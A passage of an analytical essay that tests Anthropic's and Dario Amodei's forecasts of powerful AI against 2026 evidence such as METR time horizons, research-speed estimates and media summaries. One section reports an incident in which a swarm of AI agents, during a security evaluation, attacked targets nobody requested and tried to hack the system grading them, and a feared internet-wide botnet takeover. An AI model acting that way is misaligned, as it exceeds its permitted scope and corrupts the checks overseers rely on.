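Greenblatt didn't want to wait until July 2027 to find out who was right. Apart from Amodei's forecasts about code, he knew of no Anthropic predictions for 2026 that could serve as an early test, so he wrote some on the company's behalf.

He adapted *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project in which AI of roughly this level appears in September 2027. He judged that by October 2025 the real world had reached the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before that point. For powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, there were 17 months left, so every stage had to take about 60% as long as in the scenario.

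| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Half of engineering tasks that take a person 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Engineers no longer needed | All or virtually all research engineering |
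| February 2027 | | All or virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

A speed-up of 2 means that AI helps the company as much as if every research engineer did everything, including meetings, twice as fast. The tasks are those done inside an AI company, and the times are how long they take a competent engineer who is new to the project.

Greenblatt expected actual progress by December 2026 to match what this path projected for March 2026. Engineers would be 1.75 times as fast, and AI would typically manage tasks nearly a day long. He gave a 15% chance that engineers would be more than ten times as fast by December.

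He thought powerful AI might not arrive until one to four years after engineering was fully automated, if automated engineering didn't soon lead to automated AI research, or if automated research didn't soon produce AI that could do nearly everything else. He also thought engineering might take longer to automate than a simple extrapolation would suggest. AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating the best ones, and a few skills that are hard to automate might delay the final stage.

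The path is Greenblatt's reconstruction, which Anthropic never endorsed, and it is only a middle case. Someone who gave powerful AI a 50% chance by early 2027 would also have allowed for it arriving sooner, or for progress speeding up late, so missing one checkpoint by a month or two would prove little.

### METR's time horizon

Greenblatt's main reason for doubting the date was a trend in AI performance on software tasks found by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The METR time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

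According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks used to measure time horizons are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a time horizon of two hours refers to the time a new hire or freelancer would need, not someone who knows the project. It therefore does not mean that a model can do any intellectual work a person can do in two hours.

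From 2019 to 2025 the longest METR time horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). Growth was faster towards the end. In August 2025, writing as ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, or four and a half months. The trend can be extended with one formula:

METR time horizon after *t* months = starting value × 2^(*t* ÷ doubling time in months)

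Greenblatt's starting point was about three hours in October 2025. The end of 2026 was 14 months away.

| Doubling time | METR time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 12 hours |
| 5.5 months | About 17 hours |
| 3.6 months | About 44 hours |

Greenblatt extrapolated that AI could manage 16-hour tasks. He guessed that inside an AI company, where the work is messier, it manages tasks only half as long, or one working day. On the path to powerful AI, task length had to grow tenfold between March and June 2026, from one working day to two working weeks, doubling every 27 days.

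One reader objected that the true doubling time was about three and a half months. OpenAI and Google had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which surprised many people but fitted the faster trend. The reader expected a METR time horizon of roughly three days by December 2026. Greenblatt answered that he expected a doubling time of about five and a half months, perhaps a little less, and that the path needed a doubling time of less than one month.

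The reader was closer on the trend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the length as about a working week, which is nearer 40 hours.

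Greenblatt's 16 hours was too cautious on task length, because even the lower figure is well above it with six weeks of the year left. The path was much further off. Under the path, AI would have been completing tasks of many months by September, but halving the lower figure for work inside an AI company gives less than two working days.

The comparison was less clear in the spring. The path's March checkpoint corresponds to a METR time horizon of 16 hours. Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours, which includes that figure. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to measure it against. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. One person even replied to Greenblatt's post that Anthropic's "model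 seems to be on track".

Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This affects the early part of the trend more than 2026, because beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. A bigger uncertainty for the forecast is which METR time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite value would.

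### Work that is easy to check, and work that isn't

By April 2026 Greenblatt had changed his mind about part of this. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he considered software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected AI to manage tasks of this kind about 4 times as long as METR's suite indicated, but now thought the factor was around 20, and possibly well over 100. He estimated that public models in March had a 50% success rate on such tasks when they would take a human somewhere between a month and several years.

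AI does so well on these tasks because it can write its own tests and keep trying until the software passes. A bad decision wastes time but seldom ruins the result. Greenblatt tried this on two large software projects. He spent an hour or two on instructions and did some nudging later, and AI produced what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor.

Here AI progress was ahead of the path, on which AI would usually complete huge, easily checked projects, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language, in October or November 2026. By March, Claude had written a compiler for the C language almost entirely by itself.

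AI did much worse on a hard AI research problem. It made between a few days and a little over a week of progress, limited by its difficulty in finding good ideas and choosing among them. Greenblatt thought this judgment was improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out tasks. He raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, but the early-2027 date requires that automation almost two years sooner.

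Tests in the autumn showed the same weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, which is a fair sample of what Greenblatt's third condition covers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82%. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data center.

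OpenAI has published the figures closest to the path's measure. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, it estimated that its agents had completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Greenblatt's June checkpoint was for AI to usually succeed at a large job of that kind, building the software to run a DeepSeek model on Amazon's chips.

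A success rate near 50% on tasks of two to four hours would mean that OpenAI had reached in October 2026 a level the path expected between its first two checkpoints, October 2025 and March 2026. However, this result would describe OpenAI, not Anthropic, and OpenAI's staff may give the AI their hardest tasks or keep those for themselves, which could lower or raise the success rate.

### How fast research is going

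Measures of research speed give a very different result. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, conducted about fifteen staff interviews and had access to internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

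The public part of the evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

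Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower. In August it said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

To compare these numbers with the path, one has to convert the pace of AI progress into the speed of the people doing the research. Greenblatt had published a rough formula for this in April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

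Pace of progress = ⅔ × (speed of staff)^0.55 + ⅓

The final third stands for progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need chips for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't supply chips. Staff who work four times as fast therefore make progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Running the formula backwards on METR's estimates gives these results.

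| METR's estimate of the pace | Pace if AI caused 80% of the increase | Implied speed of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic) | 1.7 times | Almost 4 times |
| 2.8 times (top of the interval) | 2.4 times | 8 times |

The 1.4 figure fits Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026 fairly well. The 1.9 figure is much closer to the path, which had engineers working about 5 times as fast in September. Which figure is right depends on whether Anthropic's models really did speed up more than everyone else's or its earlier scores were too low, which METR considered possible.

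Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought the effect on staff was larger still. She reasoned in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that doubling overall progress would at first require staff to be 4 to 9 times as fast. She settled on about 10 times because each improvement is harder to find than the last, so keeping up that pace takes more. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, but such self-reports are questionable. When they reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, Greenblatt guessed 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

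That guess did not fit his forecast well. He had expected research engineering to reach 1.75 times in December 2026, but he estimated that it got there in April, only a month after the path's checkpoint of 1.8. He had also expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's central estimate is well above that range.

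Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that an AI-driven research pace of 1.7 times normal put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario behind the path. The scenario reaches that pace in about April 2027, or in mid-December 2026 if compressed as Greenblatt compressed it. Anthropic's research speed was therefore roughly on the schedule that leads to powerful AI in March 2027.

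Lifland and colleagues did not conclude that it would arrive in March. They expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The two kinds of evidence can both be accurate. Anthropic's own benchmark index covers its unreleased models, while METR's time horizons and Epoch's tests cover public ones. AI could also make research much faster by taking over the well-specified parts while people still supply the judgment. But Greenblatt's first condition requires AI to supply the judgment too, and the path required AI to do virtually all research engineering by December. Nothing published by early December indicates that it can.

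Greenblatt had said in advance that if progress was faster than he expected but slower than the path, as it was, he would move his dates earlier, and he thought Anthropic should probably move its dates later. Even if every June checkpoint had been met, he would have raised his 6% estimate only to about 15%.

### Other objections from readers

Several readers doubted that Anthropic believed its own date. One called it a slightly stale company line that nobody had officially withdrawn, and expected Anthropic to update it or quietly drop it. Another said Anthropic's revenue projection of $70 billion for 2028 seemed very low for a company that would own a "country of geniuses". Others replied that no sensible revenue forecast could include such an event, and that companies prefer targets they can beat.

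A more technical reply explained the date by noting that Anthropic was due to have about a gigawatt of Google's AI chips by late 2026, enough to train and run much larger models by early 2027. That explains why Anthropic might expect a jump in capability then, but not why the jump would be large enough to produce powerful AI.

Some readers thought Greenblatt was too optimistic. One wrongly expected progress to level off by the end of 2025 without a new type of model. Another thought AGI needed at least one fundamental breakthrough in how efficiently models learn. Greenblatt had estimated that trend-breaking breakthroughs happen about once every ten years, and this reader suggested that AI assistance might shorten that to four to six years.

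One reader tested the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession, which uses how long a pattern has lasted to estimate the chance that it will continue. After six years of steady growth in METR's time horizon, the rule gives a 7/8 chance that the trend will last another year. The chance of a break within two years is a little over 20%, and if half of all breaks are upward, the chance of an acceleration is about 11%. Since only some accelerations would be big enough to bring powerful AI by early 2027, 6% looked reasonable.

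### What arrival or non-arrival would prove

Bayes' rule gives the weight that the final result should carry. Suppose someone thinks at the outset that the 50% forecast and the 6% forecast are equally likely to be the sound one. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by the deadline, the 50% forecast gave that outcome a probability of 0.50 and the 6% forecast gave it 0.94:

0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.94) = 35%

The 50% forecast falls from an even chance of being the sound one to about 35%. If powerful AI does arrive, the calculation is:

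0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.06) = 89%

A miss would therefore be mild evidence against Anthropic's forecast, while a hit would be strong evidence against Greenblatt's. The numbers also depend on his guess about what Anthropic meant.

| Probability Anthropic had in mind | Chance its forecast was the sound one, after a miss | After a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 81% |
| 50% | 35% | 89% |
| 75% | 21% | 93% |

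If "could" reflected Anthropic's actual view and meant a 25% chance, a miss would barely count against its forecast. If "we expect" reflected its view and meant a 75% chance, then after a miss there would be about a one in five chance that its forecast was the better of the two.

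## January to June 2026: probabilities are stated

By the start of 2026, Amodei had been forecasting for more than a year that powerful AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027. He repeated the forecast at Davos in January, in an essay later that month, in an interview in February and in another essay in June. In the interview, he gave probabilities for powerful AI arriving within a short period and within a long one.

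| Date of statement | What would arrive | Hedge | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, at Davos | AI at the level of a Nobel Prize winner in many fields | His earlier date won't prove "that far off" | 2026 or 2027, or somewhat later |
| January, at Davos | The same | "very hard for me to see" it taking more than a few years | By January 2029 to January 2031 |
| 26 January | Powerful AI | "could"; "a decent chance" | January 2027 to January 2028 |
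| 26 January | Powerful AI | "a very strong chance" | By January 2029 to January 2031 |
| 26 January | AI that builds the next AI by itself | "may" | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| 13 February | A country of geniuses | "more like a 50/50 thing" | February 2027 to February 2028, maybe February 2029 |
| 13 February | A country of geniuses | 90%, later "99%, 95%" | By February 2036 |
| June | Powerful AI | "likely", if scaling continues | June 2027 to June 2028 |

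In the table, "a few years" means three to five years, because most people in Wark's survey put the upper end of "next few years" in that range.

### "I don't think that's going to turn out to be that far off"

At Davos, Amodei shared a stage with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded Amodei that in Paris the year before he had said "we'll have" a model by 2026 or 2027 that could do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate, across many fields. She asked whether he still stood by that. The forecast she cited was firmer than Anthropic's written statement on the Paris summit, which had said "possibly".

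Amodei neither corrected her nor said yes. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said it was always hard to know exactly when something would happen, "but I don't think that's going to turn out to be that far off." He probably meant that any error in the date would be small. In February he said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two, which allows any date up to the end of 2029.

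In November 2024 he had extrapolated from models' progress from high school to PhD level. At Davos he reasoned instead from a loop, in which models that are good at coding and AI research help to build the next models, which are better at both. He thought AI might take over most of a software engineer's work within 6 to 12 months, but he didn't know how fast the rest of the loop would close. AI can't speed up every part, he said, because somebody still has to manufacture the chips, and training a model takes time. He could easily see this taking a few years, but he guessed it would go faster than people imagined.

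Hassabis also kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He agreed that progress in coding had been remarkable, but thought code and mathematics were easier to automate partly because their output can be checked. A chemist may have to make a new compound and test it to learn whether a prediction was right. He also thought that asking a good question or inventing a theory was much harder than solving an existing problem, and that "one or two missing ingredients" might remain. He didn't yet know whether AI could improve itself without a human in the loop.

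Hassabis's standard is stricter, since powerful AI can still be weak in a minority of fields. Even so, the 50% date Amodei gave in February was only about one to three years earlier than Hassabis's.

### The timing sentences in the January essay

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI, on 26 January. He repeated that timing deserved its own essay, but this time he gave a short argument and several dates.

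In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but might also be "considerably further out". He said he had already written this in *Machines of Loving Grace*. That essay, from October 2024, named 2026, which was then between one and two years away. Counted from January 2026, the same span put the earliest date at 2027.

He then explained why he saw "a strong chance it could be very soon". Three years earlier, he wrote, AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic. Now it was starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to it. He wrote that if the exponential trend continued, which was "not certain" but had a ten-year track record, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" until AI was better than people at almost everything.

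He thought even this probably underestimated the pace, because AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work. He said this feedback loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself.

He came closest to a forecast when he stated his premise for the rest of the essay. He assumed "a decent chance" that powerful AI would come in one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it would come in the next few. In a much later passage on jobs, he wrote that he suspected powerful AI would arrive "in much less than 5 years", or well before January 2031.

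These statements are compatible, since someone who gave powerful AI a 45% chance of arriving by January 2028 and an 85% chance by January 2030 could have written all of them. They are also more informative than the 2024 essay, in which Amodei gave an earliest date and almost nothing else about timing.

The evidence he cited shows progress more clearly than it supports the date. In a footnote, he noted that AI could now do tasks that take people several hours, and that METR had recently estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about four hours with 50% reliability. His own definition of powerful AI requires it to do tasks that can take weeks.

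### How the hedges disappeared

In their summaries of the essay, Semafor and Axios each condensed its timing claims to one sentence, as did Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.

| Writer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Amodei | "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out" |
| Semafor | "could be two years away" |
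| Axios | a "strong belief that within a year or two, we will face" it |
| Kahn | "will arrive within the next two years" |

Semafor kept the "could" but left out the possibility of a much longer wait. It then reported that, judging by current improvements, AI will soon be "better than humans at essentially everything". Amodei had made that claim conditional, writing "if the exponential continues". Axios quoted his conditional sentence in full, but only after telling readers that "we will face" a country of geniuses.

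Kahn changed the most, turning "could" into "will" and describing the AI as "as capable as all humans", which is not how Amodei defines powerful AI. He then suggested that this might be Amodei's "most explicit prediction yet". It looks explicit mainly because Kahn removed the hedges. Anthropic's web post of March 2025, with its "we expect" and its range of about seven months, was more explicit than any prediction in the essay.

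Kahn wasn't trying to make Amodei look good or bad. He called the essay partly a marketing message and pointed out that Amodei's forecast about code had been wrong outside Anthropic. But a knowledgeable editor writing from memory can easily drop a qualification or lengthen a timeline, and Kahn gave the forecast's horizon as six to nine months when Amodei had said three to six.

The headline of another Fortune article from the same day, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), attributes to Amodei the claim that every AI cluster "will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". But the 50 million comes from a thought experiment in which Amodei asked readers to suppose that a country of geniuses appeared somewhere in about 2027, and to "imagine, say, 50 million people".

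Eighteen days after the essay came out, Amodei put the chance of a country of geniuses within two or three years at about 50%. Taken at face value, Kahn's "will" implies a chance near 100% within two years. If powerful AI doesn't exist at the end of January 2028, Kahn's sentence will be false, but Amodei's "could" will still have been reasonable.

Amodei has complained about this kind of cropping. In a television interview that Bloomberg released in June, he said that clips of his warning about jobs "always get cut out of context to three seconds". In the full version, he said, he had always begun by admitting that he didn't know what would happen. (Bloomberg filmed him on 30 April, according to a photo caption in Egypt Independent, and the quotation comes from the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).)

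Amodei, like some reporters, has treated his earliest date for powerful AI as a prediction. In February 2026 he told Patel what he had written in *Machines of Loving Grace*: "I said we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027." The essay had given 2026 only as the earliest date. Anthropic's web post had misdescribed the essay in much the same way in March 2025.

### Ninety percent in ten years, fifty in two or three

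In his second interview with Amodei, published on 13 February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked what Amodei was seeing that made him think the goal was one year away and not ten.

Amodei said he was "at 90%" that a "country of geniuses" would exist within ten years, or by February 2036. He thought it would be crazy to say it wouldn't happen by 2035.

Amodei gave odds for the short period about half an hour later, after Patel brought up his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. Patel asked in what year he would have no preference between an editor who had worked for him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei thought the country of geniuses would be able to do that job, so he gave one estimate for both. He had a "strong view—99%, 95%" that all of it would happen in ten years. He also had "a hunch", "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one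 to two years, "maybe more like one to three".

This was the closest he had come to giving a median date. The median is February 2028 if the 50% applies to two years, or February 2029 if it applies to three. Both are later than the "late 2026 or early 2027" in Anthropic's web post. Patel read that estimate to him a minute later, and he did not correct it.

How much probability does the hunch leave for earlier dates? A simple model assumes that powerful AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, always has the same chance of arriving in the next year. With a median of *m* years,

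Chance of arrival within *t* years = 1 − 0.5^(*t* ÷ *m*)

| Powerful AI exists by | Median of two years | Median of three years |
|---|---|---|
| End of April 2027 | 34% | 24% |
| End of 2027 | 48% | 35% |
| End of 2030 | 82% | 68% |
| February 2036 | 97% | 90% |

The last row closely matches his ten-year figures, with 90% on one reading and 97% on the other, so his two sets of odds are at least consistent with each other.

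The first row conflicts with the web post. A company that "expects" powerful AI by early 2027 should give it at least a 60% chance, but the odds given by its chief executive, Amodei, imply a quarter to a third. The real figure is probably lower, since he said "one to two years" rather than "up to two" and believes progress is speeding up, which would make the second year more likely than the first. Faster progress would also raise the figures for 2030, which are too low if Amodei still agreed with Anthropic's February 2025 statement that arrival by 2030 was almost certain.

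Amodei may also have become slightly less confident. In March 2025 he was 70% or 80% sure of Nobel-level AI by March 2029. If his hunch in February 2026 was 50% by February 2029, he had lowered his estimate by 20 or 30 percentage points. If it was 50% by February 2028, the two forecasts don't conflict, because the probability could rise to 70% or 80% by March 2029. The comparison is rough because his 2025 forecast also set a lower bar for the AI.

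His other remarks in the same interview imply more confidence than the 50%. He spoke of "very high conviction" that it would happen within a few years. Asked about money, he described the slowest outcome he found plausible, in which the country of geniuses arrived in 2028. If he considers 2028 slow, he should put the probability of arrival by the end of that year well above 50%.

### Where the remaining doubt lay

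Amodei attributed about half of the remaining 10% to events that could delay powerful AI by ten years, such as turmoil inside several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroy the chip factories. He called this uncertainty irreducible, which makes his later "99%" hard to take literally.

The other half was for tasks whose results are hard to check. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel. He was "almost certain" that a reliable path to these existed, but if he had any doubt, it was about these tasks. Hassabis raised a similar objection but gave it far more weight. The doubt directly affects the forecast, because extremely good novels are part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI.

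Patel thought that worrying about this showed a lack of faith that models generalise, since people manage both kinds of task. Amodei replied that models were already carrying over skills from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. If the forecast fails, he said, models will have carried over many skills but not enough.

Patel's main objection was that models don't learn on the job. He had spent years trying to build tools to help with his podcast. A model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, but he couldn't coach it to do better, so he still hired people. Amodei had two replies:

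- Models may not need to learn on the job. They come out of training with far broader knowledge than any person, and they can pick up more from what they read during a task. A million tokens (word fragments) of text is days or weeks of reading for a human. He thought this "may just be enough" for a country of geniuses, but he didn't know for sure, and said "there may be gaps".
- Anthropic was working on the problem anyway, and there was "a good chance" of solving it in the next year or two, by February 2028.

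He was more worried about whether models could operate a computer reliably. Scores on the OSWorld test had risen steeply, but he said models had to master computer use before they could do a job like video editing.

He also admitted that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of words of training when people learn from vastly fewer. He suggested that training is partly like evolution, which gives a human brain its structure before any learning starts, and he guessed that the puzzle "probably doesn't matter".

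He still thought progress was on schedule. As he had expected, the models had advanced from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and were now "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff". They had gone further than that in code. He was most surprised that so few people had noticed.

His own scale suggests that progress has slowed. In November 2024 he had said that models were "starting to get to PhD level", after a year at each of the earlier levels. Fifteen months later they were still beginning to do PhD-level work, except in programming. The levels are too loosely defined to prove a slowdown, but they no longer show models advancing one level a year, the trend that had pointed to powerful AI by 2026 or 2027.

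### Arrival and revenue

Amodei separated the date when powerful AI exists from the date when it changes the economy. He described a fast exponential in what models can do, followed by another in how widely people use them. He called the second "not instant, not slow". He thought powerful AI might take one or two years after it arrives to bring in trillions of dollars of revenue, or possibly five, though he was skeptical of such a long delay. He found it hard to imagine that this revenue would not come before 2030.

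Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people use when a model can't do something. He argued that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI should be easier to take on than a person because it can read a company's entire message history in minutes and every copy is as good as the one the company has already tested. Amodei insisted that the delays were real, but he didn't claim that powerful AI had already arrived unnoticed. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," he said. If a country of geniuses existed, he said, everyone in Washington would know it. That gives outsiders a rough test of the forecast, because it can't later be declared correct based on something nobody noticed.

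Patel then asked why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power. He argued that a country of geniuses would be worth trillions, so a company that expected one in a year or two should want the biggest data center it could get, but Anthropic was spending less than some of its rivals.

Amodei answered that a company has to commit to data centers a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If he bought enough computing power for $1 trillion in revenue and revenue came to $800 billion, or if the geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

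Patel objected that geniuses wouldn't need customers, since they could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but thought it wasn't worth the risk of ruin.

Amodei's answer is sound. A purchase that would bankrupt the company if powerful AI came a year late is far too risky when the odds of its arrival in two or three years are only even. Even someone sure of the date might hold back, because revenue could lag behind the technology. Anthropic's caution is therefore weak evidence that Amodei privately expected a later date, though it shows that he wouldn't risk the company on a mid-2027 arrival.

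Demand soon exceeded his plans. He told Bloomberg that Anthropic had prepared for its computing power to grow tenfold a year, but its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a rate that would multiply it by about 80 in a year. He said this growth couldn't last. The growth supports his view that useful AI spreads quickly, but customers will pay for a very good programming assistant long before it can do Nobel-level work.

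### June: "likely", with a condition

In June, Amodei argued in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments had to act much faster. Amodei wrote that AI's scaling laws had more than a decade of evidence behind them, and that if they held "for only a year or two longer, we are likely to get" powerful AI. This implies a date between June 2027 and June 2028.

"Likely" is stronger than January's "decent chance", but it depends on the scaling laws lasting. Suppose he meant 75%, Kent's figure for "probable", and gave the scaling laws an 80% chance of lasting. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, plus a little for powerful AI arriving some other way. If he gave the scaling laws only a two-thirds chance, it drops to 50%, the same as his February hunch. So he may have become somewhat more confident or just put the same odds in different words.

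He had some reason for more confidence. The essay's main example of recent progress was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. He wrote that it proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from AI acting on its own perhaps not long after.

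The date also mattered more to his argument than it had in 2024, when he asked readers to assume that powerful AI would come reasonably soon. He wrote that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses". A bill that takes three years to pass will therefore come too late if powerful AI is two years away. He still hedged in places, writing "if AI really will soon be" a country of geniuses "or anything remotely close to it". The imaginary country now had 100 million inhabitants, twice as many as in January.

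## September to December 2026: the forecast date arrives

In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027". If that means October 2026 to April 2027, two of the seven months had passed by early December. In autumn 2026 Amodei published two essays calling for slower progress in AI, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time.

| Date of statement | What would happen | Hedge | Implied date |
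|---|---|---|---|
| September | AI cures most major diseases | "could" | September 2031 to September 2036 |
| September | A swarm of AI agents is able to take over the internet | "could"; "my worry" | March to September 2027 |
| September | AI reaches "critical levels of capability" | None | No date, but "an extra year or two" later if developers slow down |
| 26 October, in the prospectus | AI development speeds up significantly | Anthropic "may not identify" this until afterwards | No date |
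| 30 November | AI surpasses people "in domain after domain" | None | Already happening |

### "Drastically faster"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since "roughly this summer". He attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, which he thought was starting to happen at Anthropic and across the industry. In January he had written that AI might be one to two years from building its successor by itself, and a process that was only starting in September is consistent with that range.

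The same weekend, Amodei gave an interview to CBS News. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* quotes him as calling this growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down". According to the accompanying video's title, he "didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress". That wording is the broadcaster's, and it doesn't indicate which of his earlier expectations had been too low.

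In February he told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected. The simplest explanation for the change by September is that the acceleration came after February. But in January he had already expected AI's help with research to speed up progress, so if he was surprised in September, it was probably by the size of the effect.

Faster progress should have moved his dates earlier. His February hunch had implied a median date of February 2028 or February 2029. If progress doubled in speed at the start of July 2026, roughly the increase METR later estimated for Anthropic, and his February odds had not allowed for it, his median would move to April or October 2027. The 19 months left before the first date would shrink to just under 10, and the 31 months before the second to just under 16. This calculation overstates the change, because he had already expected some acceleration.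 He does not appear to have published a revised median.

### A dangerous swarm and "critical levels"

Amodei's other reason for wanting to slow down was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack into the system that graded them. The incident caused little damage, but he worried that "in 6–12 months" a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

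This is the most precisely dated claim he made that autumn, but it isn't a forecast of powerful AI. A swarm could be superb at breaking into computers and still be unable to design an experiment or write a good novel. The claim also covers only what a swarm could do if developers don't fix the misalignment first. If September 2027 passes without such an attack, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the swarm was too weak or developers had made it safe.

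He then argued that "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent. He compared studying their alignment at that point to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that by 2026 the models were "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research.

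The sentence about an extra year or two implies that in September he thought AI had not yet reached the critical level, but it gives no estimate of when it would. If the critical level is powerful AI and the rough medians of April and October 2027 are right, an extra year or two would move its arrival to between April 2028 and October 2029. That is close to his February median, so a slowdown of the length he wanted would do little more than cancel the acceleration.

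### An old date for curing diseases

Amodei also wrote in the essay that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", and linked to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which had given the span as "7-12 years from now".

| | Time span | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
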